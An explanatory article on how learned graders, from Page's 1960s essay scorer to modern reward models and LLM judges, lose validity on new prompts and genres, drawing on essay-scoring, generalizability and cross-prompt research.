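# How learned graders fail on new kinds of writing, and what essay scoring teaches about reward models

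## What is a learned grader, and what does it mean for its scores to be valid?

A learned grader is a program that learns from human judgements of texts to score or compare new ones. The oldest kind is the automated essay scorer, which gives student essays scores meant to match those of trained human raters. Two newer kinds grade what language models write. A reward model scores a language model's outputs during training, and the training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare texts. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate other models, among other things.

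Research on essay scoring began in the 1960s, so the field has had a long time to study a problem that all learned graders share. A grader can agree closely with people on the kind of writing it learned from, but that agreement does not show whether its scores are valid on another kind.

### Building an essay scorer

Exam staff first write a prompt (the question students answer) and a rubric (the criteria for each score). Human raters then use the rubric to score essays, typically a few hundred per prompt.

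*Automated Essay Scoring* (Li and Ng, 2024), a position paper on the state of the field, gives an example from ASAP, a widely used collection of school essays. Students had to write to their local newspaper about the effects of computers on people. The rubric runs from 1 to 6. A letter that takes a position but supports it inadequately gets a 3, and one with adequate support gets a 4. In one letter that scored 3, the student argues that computers benefit people because they offer help, entertainment and contact with others. The student lists some websites without developing the point, connects ideas poorly, and keeps repeating the phrase "so as you can see".

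A human rater can weigh all that directly, but software can only work with numbers, so a developer writes a program that converts each essay into them. The numbers can be features, such as the essay's length or rate of spelling errors, or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The developer then fits a statistical model that combines these numbers to match the raters' scores as closely as possible, and uses the fitted model to score new essays.

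Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began the first project of this kind, Project Essay Grade, in December 1964. His 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes its first trial, which used 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school. At least four teachers judged each essay independently. Clerical workers typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program took thirty measurements of each one, mostly simple counts of features such as words, commas, dashes, prepositions and spelling errors. Multiple regression then combined the measurements into a grade, using the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments.

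These grades correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' judgements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The strongest single measures were the variation in word length (0.53) and the average word length (0.51). Essay length correlated at 0.32 and the presence of a title at 0.04. In a harder test, Page took the weights from 138 essays, applied them to 138 essays by other students, and compared the results with the grades of four human judges. He asked readers to pick out the computer from a table of the results, in which every pair among the five graders correlated between 0.44 and 0.61.

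Li and Ng's survey *Automated Essay Scoring* (separate from their position paper of the same main title) sorts the systems since Page into generations. The early systems rely on hand-made rules and features. A prominent example is e-rater, which the exam company Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes its second version, which computes a small set of features for qualities such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result so that its mean and spread match those of a human rater. In the 2010s, public collections of scored essays let researchers fit machine-learning models with many more features.

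From about 2016, neural networks replaced hand-picked features with embeddings, which the network learns so that essays of similar quality get similar numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret. The most recent approach gives a large language model the rubric, sometimes with a few scored essays as examples, and asks for a score. In their 2024 survey, Li and Ng reported that this worked considerably worse than models fitted to scored essays, but that finding applies to the language models available at the time.

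### Page's "trin" and "prox"

In 1966, Page introduced two terms of his own, trin and prox. A trin is an intrinsic quality that matters to a human judge, and a prox is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes Page's original example, in which the trin is diction, or "aptness of word choice". A computer of that time could not determine whether a word was apt in its context, so the prox was the proportion of words missing from a list of common words. Page expected students with better diction to use more of these uncommon words. Today, the usual terms are construct (for trin) and proxy (for prox).

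This proxy worked in Page's own sample, where the number of common words in an essay correlated at −0.48 with the teachers' judgements. Essays with fewer common words tended to get better marks. But the link depends on who is writing and how. Perelman, a critic of automated scoring at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares a proxy to a private library, whose owner is probably well read, although interior decorators also buy books in bulk. Similarly, a student who uses an uncommon word does better on Page's proxy even if the word is wrong.

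Page's results on creativity show how well proxies can predict ratings of a quality they don't measure. In 1966, a group of 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers to each essay. After corrections for chance and for disagreement among the teachers, predictions from the same thirty measures had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings for creativity and 0.69 with those for mechanics. Page concluded that creativity seemed hard to grade because the teachers agreed with one another less about it than about the other traits. That may well be right statistically, but the thirty measures, which include dashes, colons and prepositions, don't seem to capture originality. Presumably the students whom teachers found creative also used longer words and more commas, and the regression relied on that.

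### Measuring agreement

Most research on essay scoring reports agreement as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares two sets of scores, penalises large disagreements by their square, and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. On a scale with N possible scores, the definition in the survey by Li and Ng is:

w_ij = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

QWK = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

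O_ij is the number of essays with human score i and machine score j. E_ij is the number expected if each grader kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Take ten invented essays on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Essay | Words | Human score | Machine score | Squared difference |
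|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 170 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 190 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 220 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 260 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 240 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| G | 290 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 330 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| I | 340 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| J | 410 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For the chance term, the human gave two 1s and the machine gave four 3s, so we would expect 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8 essays to get a 1 from the human and a 3 from the machine by chance. Each has a squared difference of 4, so this combination contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The contributions from all sixteen combinations add up to 17. Both totals are divided by (N − 1)² = 9, which cancels, so QWK = 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76.

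Because QWK squares each error, one large error can lower it more than several small ones. Suppose another machine matched the human exactly on nine of these essays but gave essay J a 1 instead of a 4. Its one error would contribute 9, the chance total would be 21, and QWK would fall to 1 − 9/21, or about 0.57, even though this machine matched the human more often than the first.

The machine in the table only counts words. It gives essays under 150 words a 1, those with 150 to 249 a 2, those with 250 to 349 a 3, and anything longer a 4. QWK doesn't reflect how the machine chose its scores, because the formula uses only pairs of scores. A grader that weighed the arguments in each essay would also get a QWK of 0.76 if it gave the same ten scores.

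Something close to this happens with real essays. Education Week (1995), reporting on a later version of Page's program, mentioned that human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Attali and Burstein, who were building a commercial scorer themselves, called it a common finding that scores based on length alone agree with a human rater almost as well as two human raters agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they added. They also pointed out that human raters disagree with each other, which limits how well any scorer can agree with them, and that a developer can raise agreement by squeezing the machine's scores into a narrower range, without making the scorer any better at grading.

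Attali and Burstein preferred to check how a score relates to other evidence about the same writer, including that writer's essay on a different prompt. That is a better test, but a student who writes one long essay will probably write another, so the two scores may agree partly because of length.

### What makes a score valid

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of ETS argued that validity cannot be reduced to a correlation. It belongs to how people interpret and use a score, not to the test itself. An essay score might be valid as a report on one timed persuasive letter but not as evidence that the student can write a laboratory report. Messick called whether a score's meaning holds across groups and settings "a persistent and perennial empirical question". Evidence from other tasks sets the limits of that meaning.

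*Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) treats a score as an argument about a piece of writing. For an automated scorer, the evidence for that argument is the features the algorithm measures. If none of them relates to the strength of the reasoning, the score is a claim about the whole essay based on only part of it.

Messick named two ways a score can fail to be valid. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside that quality raises or lowers the score. For example, difficult wording on a science test gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of science deserves, while a famous passage on a reading test gives higher scores to people who already know it.

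Messick held that both threats affect every assessment, and the word counter from the table is an extreme case. It leaves out argument, organisation and everything else in the rubric, so a student can improve an argument and see no change in the score. A student can also gain a point by adding empty sentences, because the score depends on length.

It is often hard to say which influences on a score are irrelevant, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of broader mathematical ability. Essay length is similarly ambiguous. A longer letter has room for fuller reasons, which the newspaper rubric rewards, so part of the link between length and score is legitimate, though how much depends on the task.

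### Reward models and LLM judges

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices. The reward model gives each response a number, r, and the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

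P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If response A has a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person prefers A. With equal rewards it gives 0.5, and with a difference of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the first example the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a choice to which the model assigned a low probability changes it more.

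The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own, whereas a 4 on an essay rubric comes with a description. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, so the data contain no comparisons between a good poem and a good proof. How rewards on one kind of task compare with rewards on another depends on what the model happens to learn.

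Reward models take two main forms. A scalar reward model is a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number, with no explanation. A generative reward model writes out reasoning about the responses, then gives a verdict, either a score or a choice between them. Developers can train it by rewarding verdicts that match human preferences.

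An LLM judge can look just like a generative reward model from the outside, but it doesn't need special training for grading. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that score one text at a time, compare two, or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. They may also give an explanation or suggestions along with the verdict. People use these judges to evaluate models, provide feedback during training, and label or generate data. Developers don't have to fit a judge to ratings from the task at hand, so it depends on human judgement less directly. Human judgement influences it through the language model's general training, which normally includes human preferences, and through the human ratings that developers check the judge against.

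Those checks have mostly been correlations, and Chehbouni and colleagues think they prove less than people assume. Their example is SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The original annotators had a definition of fluency and rated it from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies used the same ratings to validate LLM judges but gave the judges scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study left fluency undefined, and another used its own definition. It is unclear what a correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings measures.

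The word-counting problem has also returned in benchmarks for chatbot judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted predictors to MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people vote between pairs of chatbot answers. The predictors had access only to surface form, such as length, punctuation and formatting, but they matched 67.4% of the human votes, where guessing would match 50%. The data don't show whether people on this task prefer certain lengths and formats or whether length merely goes along with what they value. In either case, a judge could score well above chance on MT-Bench without understanding the content. Surface-form predictors reached only 54.7% on RM-Bench, whose designers deliberately varied the style of the answers within each comparison.

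Chen and colleagues also tested seven LLM judges for problems that closely match Messick's two threats. They edited sentences that reported scientific findings. Some edits changed only the word order, format or register, which should not affect a judgment of whether the claim goes beyond its evidence. Other edits made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance by deleting a "may" or by extending a result from one case to all cases. Three human annotators confirmed which edits had which effect. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, and on 21% where the edit removed a hedge. They would therefore have passed a test that measured only stability. The seven were mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better, but the same method would reveal this gap in any grader that had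 it.

The raters whose scores are used to train an essay scorer work from a rubric and are usually trained to use it, while the people who compare chatbot answers for a reward model may have neither a rubric nor training. A reward model's scores are also used to train another system, and ranking a fixed set of answers correctly does not by itself show that the scores are fit for that purpose. But essay scorers and reward models are both fitted to human judgements on a limited sample of tasks. On those tasks, a wrong score shows up as a disagreement with a person, and the fitting reduces it. On any other task there is no such correction, and the scores are only as good as the proxies for quality that carry over. Li and Ng note in their survey that essay scorers fitted to one prompt often do considerably worse on another.

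## How well do human raters' scores carry over from one genre to another?

Automated essay scorers learn from human scores, but a pupil may get a high score for a story and a low one for a letter, and another teacher might have scored both differently. A scorer could therefore match one set of human scores perfectly and still be a poor measure of how well a school's pupils write.

Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, measured how much of a score depends on the writer and how much on everything else. They used 12 texts from each of 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12. The pupils wrote on three topics in each of four genres: persuasive letters to invented companies, argumentative essays to prepare for a class discussion, adventure stories for a school newspaper, and personal stories. The three letters, for example, were about promotional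 campaigns involving supermarket toys, musical tickets from a petrol station, and a CD from a chocolate company. Earlier studies had mostly set one task in each genre or several tasks in a single genre, which made it impossible to separate the effect of genre from that of topic.

Three student teachers from a pool of 32 scored each text by comparing it with an average text on the same task. The average text counted as 100 points, so a text that seemed twice as good got 200 and one that seemed half as good got 50.

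### Splitting a score into its sources

Bouwer and colleagues analysed these scores with generalizability theory, a statistical method that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method using a writing test. The researcher first decides which prompts and raters would be acceptable. A pupil's universe score is the average score the pupil would get over all of them. No pupil can answer every acceptable prompt, so the researcher has to estimate the universe score from a sample of prompts and raters.

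The researcher then collects scores from many pupils on several tasks and splits the variance (the spread of the scores) into parts. If every pupil scores ten points lower on letters than on stories, that is an effect of genre, and the order of the pupils stays the same. If Anna scores higher than Ben on stories but lower on letters, that is an interaction between writer and genre, and a teacher who had seen only their stories would rank them wrongly for letters.

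Bouwer and colleagues found these shares:

| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 10.0% | Some pupils write better than others overall |
| Genre | 11.4% | Average scores differ between genres |
| Writer by genre | 4.0% | The order of pupils changes between genres |
| Task within genre | 1.7% | Average scores differ between topics in a genre |
| Writer by task within genre | 19.1% | The order of pupils changes between topics in a genre |
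| Rater within task | 18.1% | Some raters are stricter than others on the same task |
| Residual | 35.7% | Raters order the pupils differently, plus all other error |

General differences between writers account for only a tenth of the variance in scores. Changing the topic within a genre shifted pupils' rankings much more than changing the genre itself. A pupil who wrote a good letter about supermarket toys could easily write a poor one about musical tickets.

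The 11% for genre is harder to interpret because raters scored each task against its own average text, and the choice of that text affects all the scores on the task. Some of the difference between genres could therefore come from the comparison texts.

### How many texts a ranking needs

The last step is to use the shares to predict how well other tests would work. If the aim is to rank pupils, the effects of genre, task and rater drop out, because a hard topic or a strict rater lowers everyone's score equally. This assumes that all pupils do the same tasks and that the same raters read all the texts on a task. The remaining sources of error shrink as the test includes more genres, texts and raters. With G genres, T texts in total and R raters per text, the generalizability coefficient is:

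coefficient = 9.98 / (9.98 + 4.01/G + 19.13/T + 35.71/(T × R))

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in pupils' average scores that reflects general writing skill. Bouwer and colleagues aimed for at least 0.70.

With one text and one rater, the calculation is 9.98 / (9.98 + 4.01 + 19.13 + 35.71) = 9.98 / 68.83, or about 0.15. This is also the correlation to expect between two texts by the same pupils in different genres, with one rater for each text. For two texts in the same genre, the writer-by-genre share counts as common ground too, and the expected correlation rises to about 0.20. (Bouwer and colleagues give 0.32 as the correlation between texts, but that is the square root of the writer's 10% share, which describes how a single score relates to the universe score.)

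Twelve texts over four genres, with two raters each, do much better:

9.98 / (9.98 + 4.01/4 + 19.13/12 + 35.71/24) = 9.98 / 14.06 = 0.71

If all twelve texts are in one genre, the writer-by-genre share no longer shrinks:

9.98 / (9.98 + 4.01 + 19.13/12 + 35.71/24) = 9.98 / 17.07 = 0.58

More letters would help a little, but even with unlimited letters and raters, the coefficient could not exceed 9.98 / (9.98 + 4.01), which is also 0.71. Adding raters to a single text helps even less. With unlimited raters, the coefficient would reach only 0.30, because one text doesn't show how the pupil would have done on another topic, however many people score it.

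Deciding whether a pupil meets a fixed standard is harder than ranking pupils, because a strict rater or a difficult genre can put a pupil's score below it. Bouwer and colleagues estimated that this decision would require 24 texts, four in each of six genres, with three raters per text, which few schools could manage.

### Uneven writers and uneven raters

When a pupil gets a high score for a story and a low one for a letter, the pupil may be better at stories, or the raters may judge letters differently. These explanations are easy to confuse but call for different remedies. Adding genres to the test helps if pupils' ability varies by genre, but if the raters are inconsistent, they need better instructions or each text needs more raters.

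When Bouwer and colleagues analysed each genre separately, differences in strictness between raters made up 14% of the variance in scores for personal stories, 19% for adventure stories, and 24% for persuasive letters and argumentative essays. They suggest that raters knew best what a good personal story looks like.

Raters can differ in strictness and still agree about which texts are better. By that second measure, personal stories were no easier to judge. The estimated reliability of a single rater was 0.49 to 0.61 for the three personal stories and 0.62 to 0.65 for the letters. Raters disagreed in both ways about argumentative essays, which had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.58.

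The pupils also performed more consistently in some genres than in others. Differences between writers made up 24% of the variance in scores for personal stories and 12% to 15% for the other genres. Three personal stories with three raters each are therefore enough to rank pupils in that genre with a reliability of about 0.70, while the other genres need five texts and five raters. Bouwer and colleagues think pupils are more consistent in personal stories because children of this age often tell stories about themselves at school but rarely write to companies.

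The design can't fully separate changes in the pupils' writing from changes in how raters judged it. Each task had its own comparison text and its own juries, so raters may have used different criteria from one task to the next. If they cared about structure in one letter and tone in another, the pupils' rankings would change even if their writing had stayed the same. Bouwer and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much because the juries were reasonably consistent on every task, but a jury would also be consistent if all its members changed their criteria in the same way.

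Experience made little overall difference. A separate group of 17 teachers, each with at least five years in the upper primary grades, also scored the persuasive letters in juries. Strictness accounted for 18% of the variance in their scores, compared with 24% for the student teachers, but their rankings changed more from letter to letter (30% against 23%). These two effects nearly cancel out. Calculated from the published shares, the coefficient for one letter scored by one rater is 0.21 for the experienced teachers and 0.20 for the student teachers.

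That fits reasonably well with the wider research reviewed in *Guidelines for the Validation of Writing Assessment in Intervention Studies* (Bouwer, Van Steendam and Lesterhuis, 2024). Experienced raters often agree more than novices do with one another and with their own earlier scores, most clearly when they judge language use. Novices can judge content and structure about as reliably. So an experienced rater may give a given letter a more dependable score, but that doesn't make the letter better evidence of how well the pupil will write the next one.

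### Younger, weaker and adult writers

The exact percentages depend on who is writing and how the raters work, but other studies have also found that the quality of a person's writing varies from task to task. Schoonen (2005), in *Generalizability of writing scores*, had 89 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12 write four essays each, and five raters scored every essay for content and organisation and for language use. Tasks contributed more to the variance in scores than raters did, although the amounts depended heavily on which quality was scored and how. According to the review by Bouwer, Van Steendam and Lesterhuis, Schoonen's scores for language use carried over between tasks better than those for content and organisation. Language use is also easier for computers to measure, so a machine's scores could look more consistent across tasks than a human's partly because they leave out the qualities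 that vary more.

In *Assessing the Writing Achievement of Young Struggling Writers*, Graham, Hebert and colleagues (2016) studied 137 children in grades 2 and 3 in Washington, D.C. Their teachers had identified them as struggling writers, and all had scored in the bottom quarter on a story-writing test. Each child wrote a story, a personal narrative, an opinion essay and an informative text. One might expect such children to write equally poorly in every genre, since they know less about how genres differ.

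Scores were still inconsistent across genres, with correlations ranging from 0.44 between stories and informative texts to 0.60 between personal narratives and opinion essays. Graham and colleagues estimated that a coefficient of 0.80 would take five texts. Reaching the 0.90 they wanted for decisions about individual children, such as who gets special teaching, would take eleven.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.15 from the Dutch data, possibly because each score was the average of two raters and the researchers corrected spelling and punctuation before the raters saw the texts. There was only one text per genre, so the study can't show whether the children struggled with the genre or the topic.

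Graham and colleagues also reported the reliability of the raters' scores, which was between 0.87 and 0.93 for stories, personal narratives and opinion essays, but only 0.79 (grade 2) and 0.72 (grade 3) for informative texts. Opinion essays were among the easiest texts to agree on, whereas the Dutch raters had trouble with argumentative essays. How hard a genre is to rate apparently depends a lot on the task and the instructions.

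The same children wrote fewer words in their opinion essays than in their informative texts, yet in grade 3 the opinion essays got higher quality scores. A scorer that gave the same credit for length in both genres, like the word counter in the previous section, would tend to put those grade 3 texts in the wrong order.

Adults probably write more consistently across tasks than school students do. Bouwer, Van Steendam and Lesterhuis cite research that found this when comparing university students with ninth-graders. But an adult's score on one text is still a weak guide to their score on another. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes* covered 217 students who had taken the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and had each submitted two pieces of writing from their courses. Two readers' scores for the same piece correlated at 0.70. The average score over both pieces had an estimated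 reliability of 0.54, which implies a correlation of only about 0.37 between the two pieces' scores. That may be a low estimate, since the course assignments could differ a lot. The GRE's essay score correlated with the course writing scores at 0.35, slightly below the 0.37 for its verbal section.

### Rating against example texts

Raters who get no guidance can disagree widely. *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) describes a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 people from different professions to grade 300 texts without any criteria. Every text received at least five different grades. The average correlation between raters was 0.41 among English teachers and 0.22 among business executives. Some raters cared mainly about ideas, others about form, style, mechanics or wording.

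Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh tested a procedure that gives raters a shared standard without telling them how to weigh each feature. Raters receive five example texts, called benchmarks, set at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, with an explanation of each score. They then judge each new text as a whole and place it on this scale.

In their first experiment, 36 university students with no training rated persuasive letters by 34 primary pupils, who had written two each. Some raters used the benchmarks. Others gave an overall impression from 1 to 10, or filled in a checklist of 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the letter had a formal salutation. The variance divided as follows:

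| Source | Overall impression | Benchmarks | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| Task | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Writer by task | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| Rater within task | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Residual | 26% | 35% | 37% |

The benchmarks and the checklist both made raters more similar in strictness. But the checklist made scores depend more on the particular task, presumably because a pupil could miss several of its specific points in one letter and not in the other. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh conclude that benchmark scores generalise best.

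That conclusion depends on counting raters' strictness as error. If the same raters read every pupil's letter, their strictness doesn't affect the ranking, and the shares above give 0.39 for one letter scored by overall impression and 0.38 for one scored with benchmarks. Benchmarks help when raters divide the texts among themselves, so that one pupil gets a strict rater and another a lenient one. People who collect labels to train a machine often have to divide the texts this way.

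A second experiment tested whether raters could use the same benchmarks on other kinds of text. Ten students rated 120 texts with benchmarks from one of the two letter-writing tasks. On letters about the benchmark topic, the average of five raters had a reliability of 0.92 with one set of benchmarks and 0.91 with the other. Changing the topic made little difference, with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.92. On letters advising another pupil how to get good grades, reliability fell to 0.87 and 0.84, and only the fall to 0.84 was statistically significant.

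Averaging over five raters makes that fall look smaller than it is. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of an average into that of a single rater, and it turns a fall from 0.92 to 0.84 into one from about 0.70 to 0.51. Tiredness may explain some of the fall, because everyone rated the letters of advice last. But a letter of advice is still a letter, and reliability might have fallen further with a story. The experiment measured only whether raters agreed, and they could agree on the wrong scores if they all judged advice by the standards of persuasion.

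Raters can also compare pupils' texts with one another instead of using a scale, much as people compare chatbot answers for a reward model. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* that these comparisons gave results highly consistent with benchmark ratings, although the benchmark scores clustered towards the middle.

### Is variation across tasks really error?

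All these calculations treat differences in how well a pupil writes across tasks as error, and some researchers object to that. They hold what they call the interactionalist view, that writing ability always depends on the context. If someone writes moving stories but clumsy letters, that difference is part of their ability, and an average score describes neither the stories nor the letters. On this view, the 19% of variance that the Dutch analysis treats as noise would be part of what the test should measure.

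Knowing a topic and understanding an audience are part of writing well, so it seems odd to call them measurement error. Generalizability theory can instead count them as part of the quality being measured. In Brennan's invented example, a test with three prompts and two raters has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 when the prompts are a sample from many. If the investigator cares only about those three prompts, differences in how well a writer does on each prompt count as quality instead of error, and the coefficient rises to 0.88. The scores are the same, but the investigator can no longer conclude anything about other prompts.

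The Dutch shares allow the same calculation for rankings:

| Scores available | As evidence about these tasks | As evidence about the same genre or genres | As evidence about writing in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, one rater | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Twelve texts in one genre, two raters | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Twelve texts in four genres, two raters | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

If the objection is right and ability differs from task to task, the left-hand columns are the ones to trust, and a school should report how well a pupil writes persuasive letters rather than how well the pupil writes in general. But there would then be even less reason to expect a pupil's score on a letter to predict their score on a story.

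### What a single label is worth to a machine

Many training datasets contain one text per writer, on one prompt, scored by one or two raters. According to the Dutch figures, such a score predicts fairly well how other raters would rank the same text, but it is a poor guide to how the pupil writes in general.

More data solves only part of this problem. With thousands of essays, a model can average out much of the random disagreement between raters, because a rater's passing mood isn't consistently related to the text. But a rater's lasting preferences are, so if a single rater who cares mostly about style scores all the essays, the model will learn to treat style as quality. More essays on the same prompt don't help with the variation between tasks either, since they can't show which patterns would earn a high score on other tasks. Even a model that reproduced the average judgement of unlimited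 raters would rank the Dutch pupils by general skill with a reliability of only 0.30 from one text each.

The percentages come from 11- and 12-year-olds and shouldn't be applied to language models, but developers could use the same method to measure how much the scores from a panel of LLM judges depend on the task and the judge. Comparing two answers to the same instruction removes some of the error, because a hard task or a strict rater affects both answers alike. But one person's preference between two poems is mainly evidence about those poems and that person's taste. It is weak evidence about which model would write the better poem on another subject, and even weaker evidence about which would write the better report.

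## How much accuracy do essay scorers lose on new prompts and genres?

Most claims that machines grade as well as people come from tests on familiar prompts. In the best-known test, *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays* (2012), Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine scoring systems on American school essays for eight prompts. Developers fitted their systems to graded essays for each prompt, then used them to score other students' essays for the same prompt. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the machines' scores were similar to those of human raters, and the claim got a lot of publicity.

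In a critique published the following year, Perelman pointed out that more than half of the responses were little more than paragraph-length answers to questions about a reading passage. He also objected to the way Shermis and Hamner measured agreement. They compared human raters with each other but machines with the final score, which by Perelman's account favoured the machines on half of the prompts. A final score that combines two ratings is steadier than either rating alone, so a machine can agree with it more closely than two people agree with each other, even if the machine grades no better than they do.

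Even without these problems, the result would apply only to prompts for which the systems already had graded essays. An exam board that sets new prompts every term would have to grade a few hundred essays on each one before the system could score the rest.

### Holding out one prompt at a time

Students in grades 7 to 10 wrote the ASAP essays mentioned earlier, which come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public competition held alongside that study. According to *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2026), the vast majority of recent scorers have been tested only on ASAP.

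To imitate a new prompt, researchers train a scorer on seven of the eight ASAP prompts and have it score the essays for the eighth. They repeat this until they have held out every prompt once. Ridley, He and colleagues (2020), in *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer*, ran this test on several scorers. The last three columns give the QWK of three of them on each held-out prompt:

| Prompt | Genre | Essays | Average words | Score range | Word network | Features alone | PAES |
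|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive | 1,783 | 350 | 2–12 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Persuasive | 1,800 | 350 | 1–6 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Source-dependent | 1,726 | 150 | 0–3 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Source-dependent | 1,772 | 150 | 0–3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Source-dependent | 1,805 | 150 | 0–4 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 6 | Source-dependent | 1,800 | 150 | 0–4 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
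| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 250 | 0–30 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 650 | 0–60 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | | | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The word network turns every word into an embedding and combines the embeddings into a representation of each sentence, then of the whole essay. The much simpler "features alone" system measures general properties such as length, readability, clauses per sentence, variety of vocabulary and the share of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, then combines them with fitted weights. PAES, the system Ridley and colleagues propose, adds these features to a network that receives each word's part of speech but not the word itself.

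The best scorers reach a QWK of about 0.80 to 0.82 on ASAP when tested on the prompts they were trained on, according to research reviewed in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026). On new prompts, PAES scores 0.12 or 0.13 lower than that, and the word network scores much lower still.

### Why simple features did so well

Ridley and colleagues explain the word network's failure with two sentences, "I think computers are necessary" and "I believe censorship is useful". The two may be equally good in their own essays but have very different embeddings. A network trained on essays about computers can learn which words go with high scores on that topic, but that doesn't help it score essays about censorship. Both sentences have the same sequence of parts of speech (pronoun, verb, noun, verb, adjective). When Ridley and colleagues gave the network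 parts of speech instead of words, its average QWK rose from 0.44 to 0.49.

Adding the general features to the word network helped more, bringing it to 0.59. But the features alone reached 0.64, so including the words made the scorer worse.

Li and Ng went further in *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring* (2024). They replaced the elaborate networks with a very simple one, fed it a large set of features, and matched the best published results on held-out ASAP prompts. The features capture less about writing quality than a network does, but what they measure, such as length and variety of vocabulary, happened to go with high scores on all eight prompts.

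Ridley and colleagues also rescaled each feature separately for each prompt, so that it always ran from 0 to 1. A 300-word response then counts as long for prompt 3 and short for prompt 8. Rescaling removes much of the difference between prompts, but it requires a batch of essays on the new prompt before the scorer can grade any of them. An exam board would have such a batch, but a teacher with a single essay couldn't use the method. In *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* (2026), Li and Ng study a more deliberate version of the same idea, transductive learning, in which the scorer trains partly on the ungraded essays it is about to score.

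Researchers have proposed many scorers with more elaborate designs since 2020, but results on this test have improved little. *Towards Prompt Generalization* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares overall-score results on held-out ASAP prompts. PAES gets 0.657, and the best system, from 2023, gets 0.674. The paper's own system, which compares each essay with a copy whose grammar another program has corrected, gets 0.670 to 0.672 in its main versions. Results for separate traits, such as content and organisation, have improved more, from an average of 0.51 to 0.58.

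When different research groups run the same scorer, their results can differ by more than that progress. Do and colleagues list a QWK of 0.671 for PMAES, a 2023 scorer, but Li and Ng got 0.599 when they ran it for *ICLE++*. Ridley and colleagues also could not reproduce the published results of an earlier system. A difference of 0.02 between two methods on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the loss of more than 0.1 on new prompts is too large and too consistent to be explained by differences between runs.

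### How much of the loss is due to genre?

Holding out an ASAP prompt changes the topic and often the genre, but also the students' grade level, the essay length and the score scale. Li and Ng call training on persuasive essays and then grading stories "a rather strange setup", because the two have different rubrics and a good story doesn't need the qualities of a good argument.

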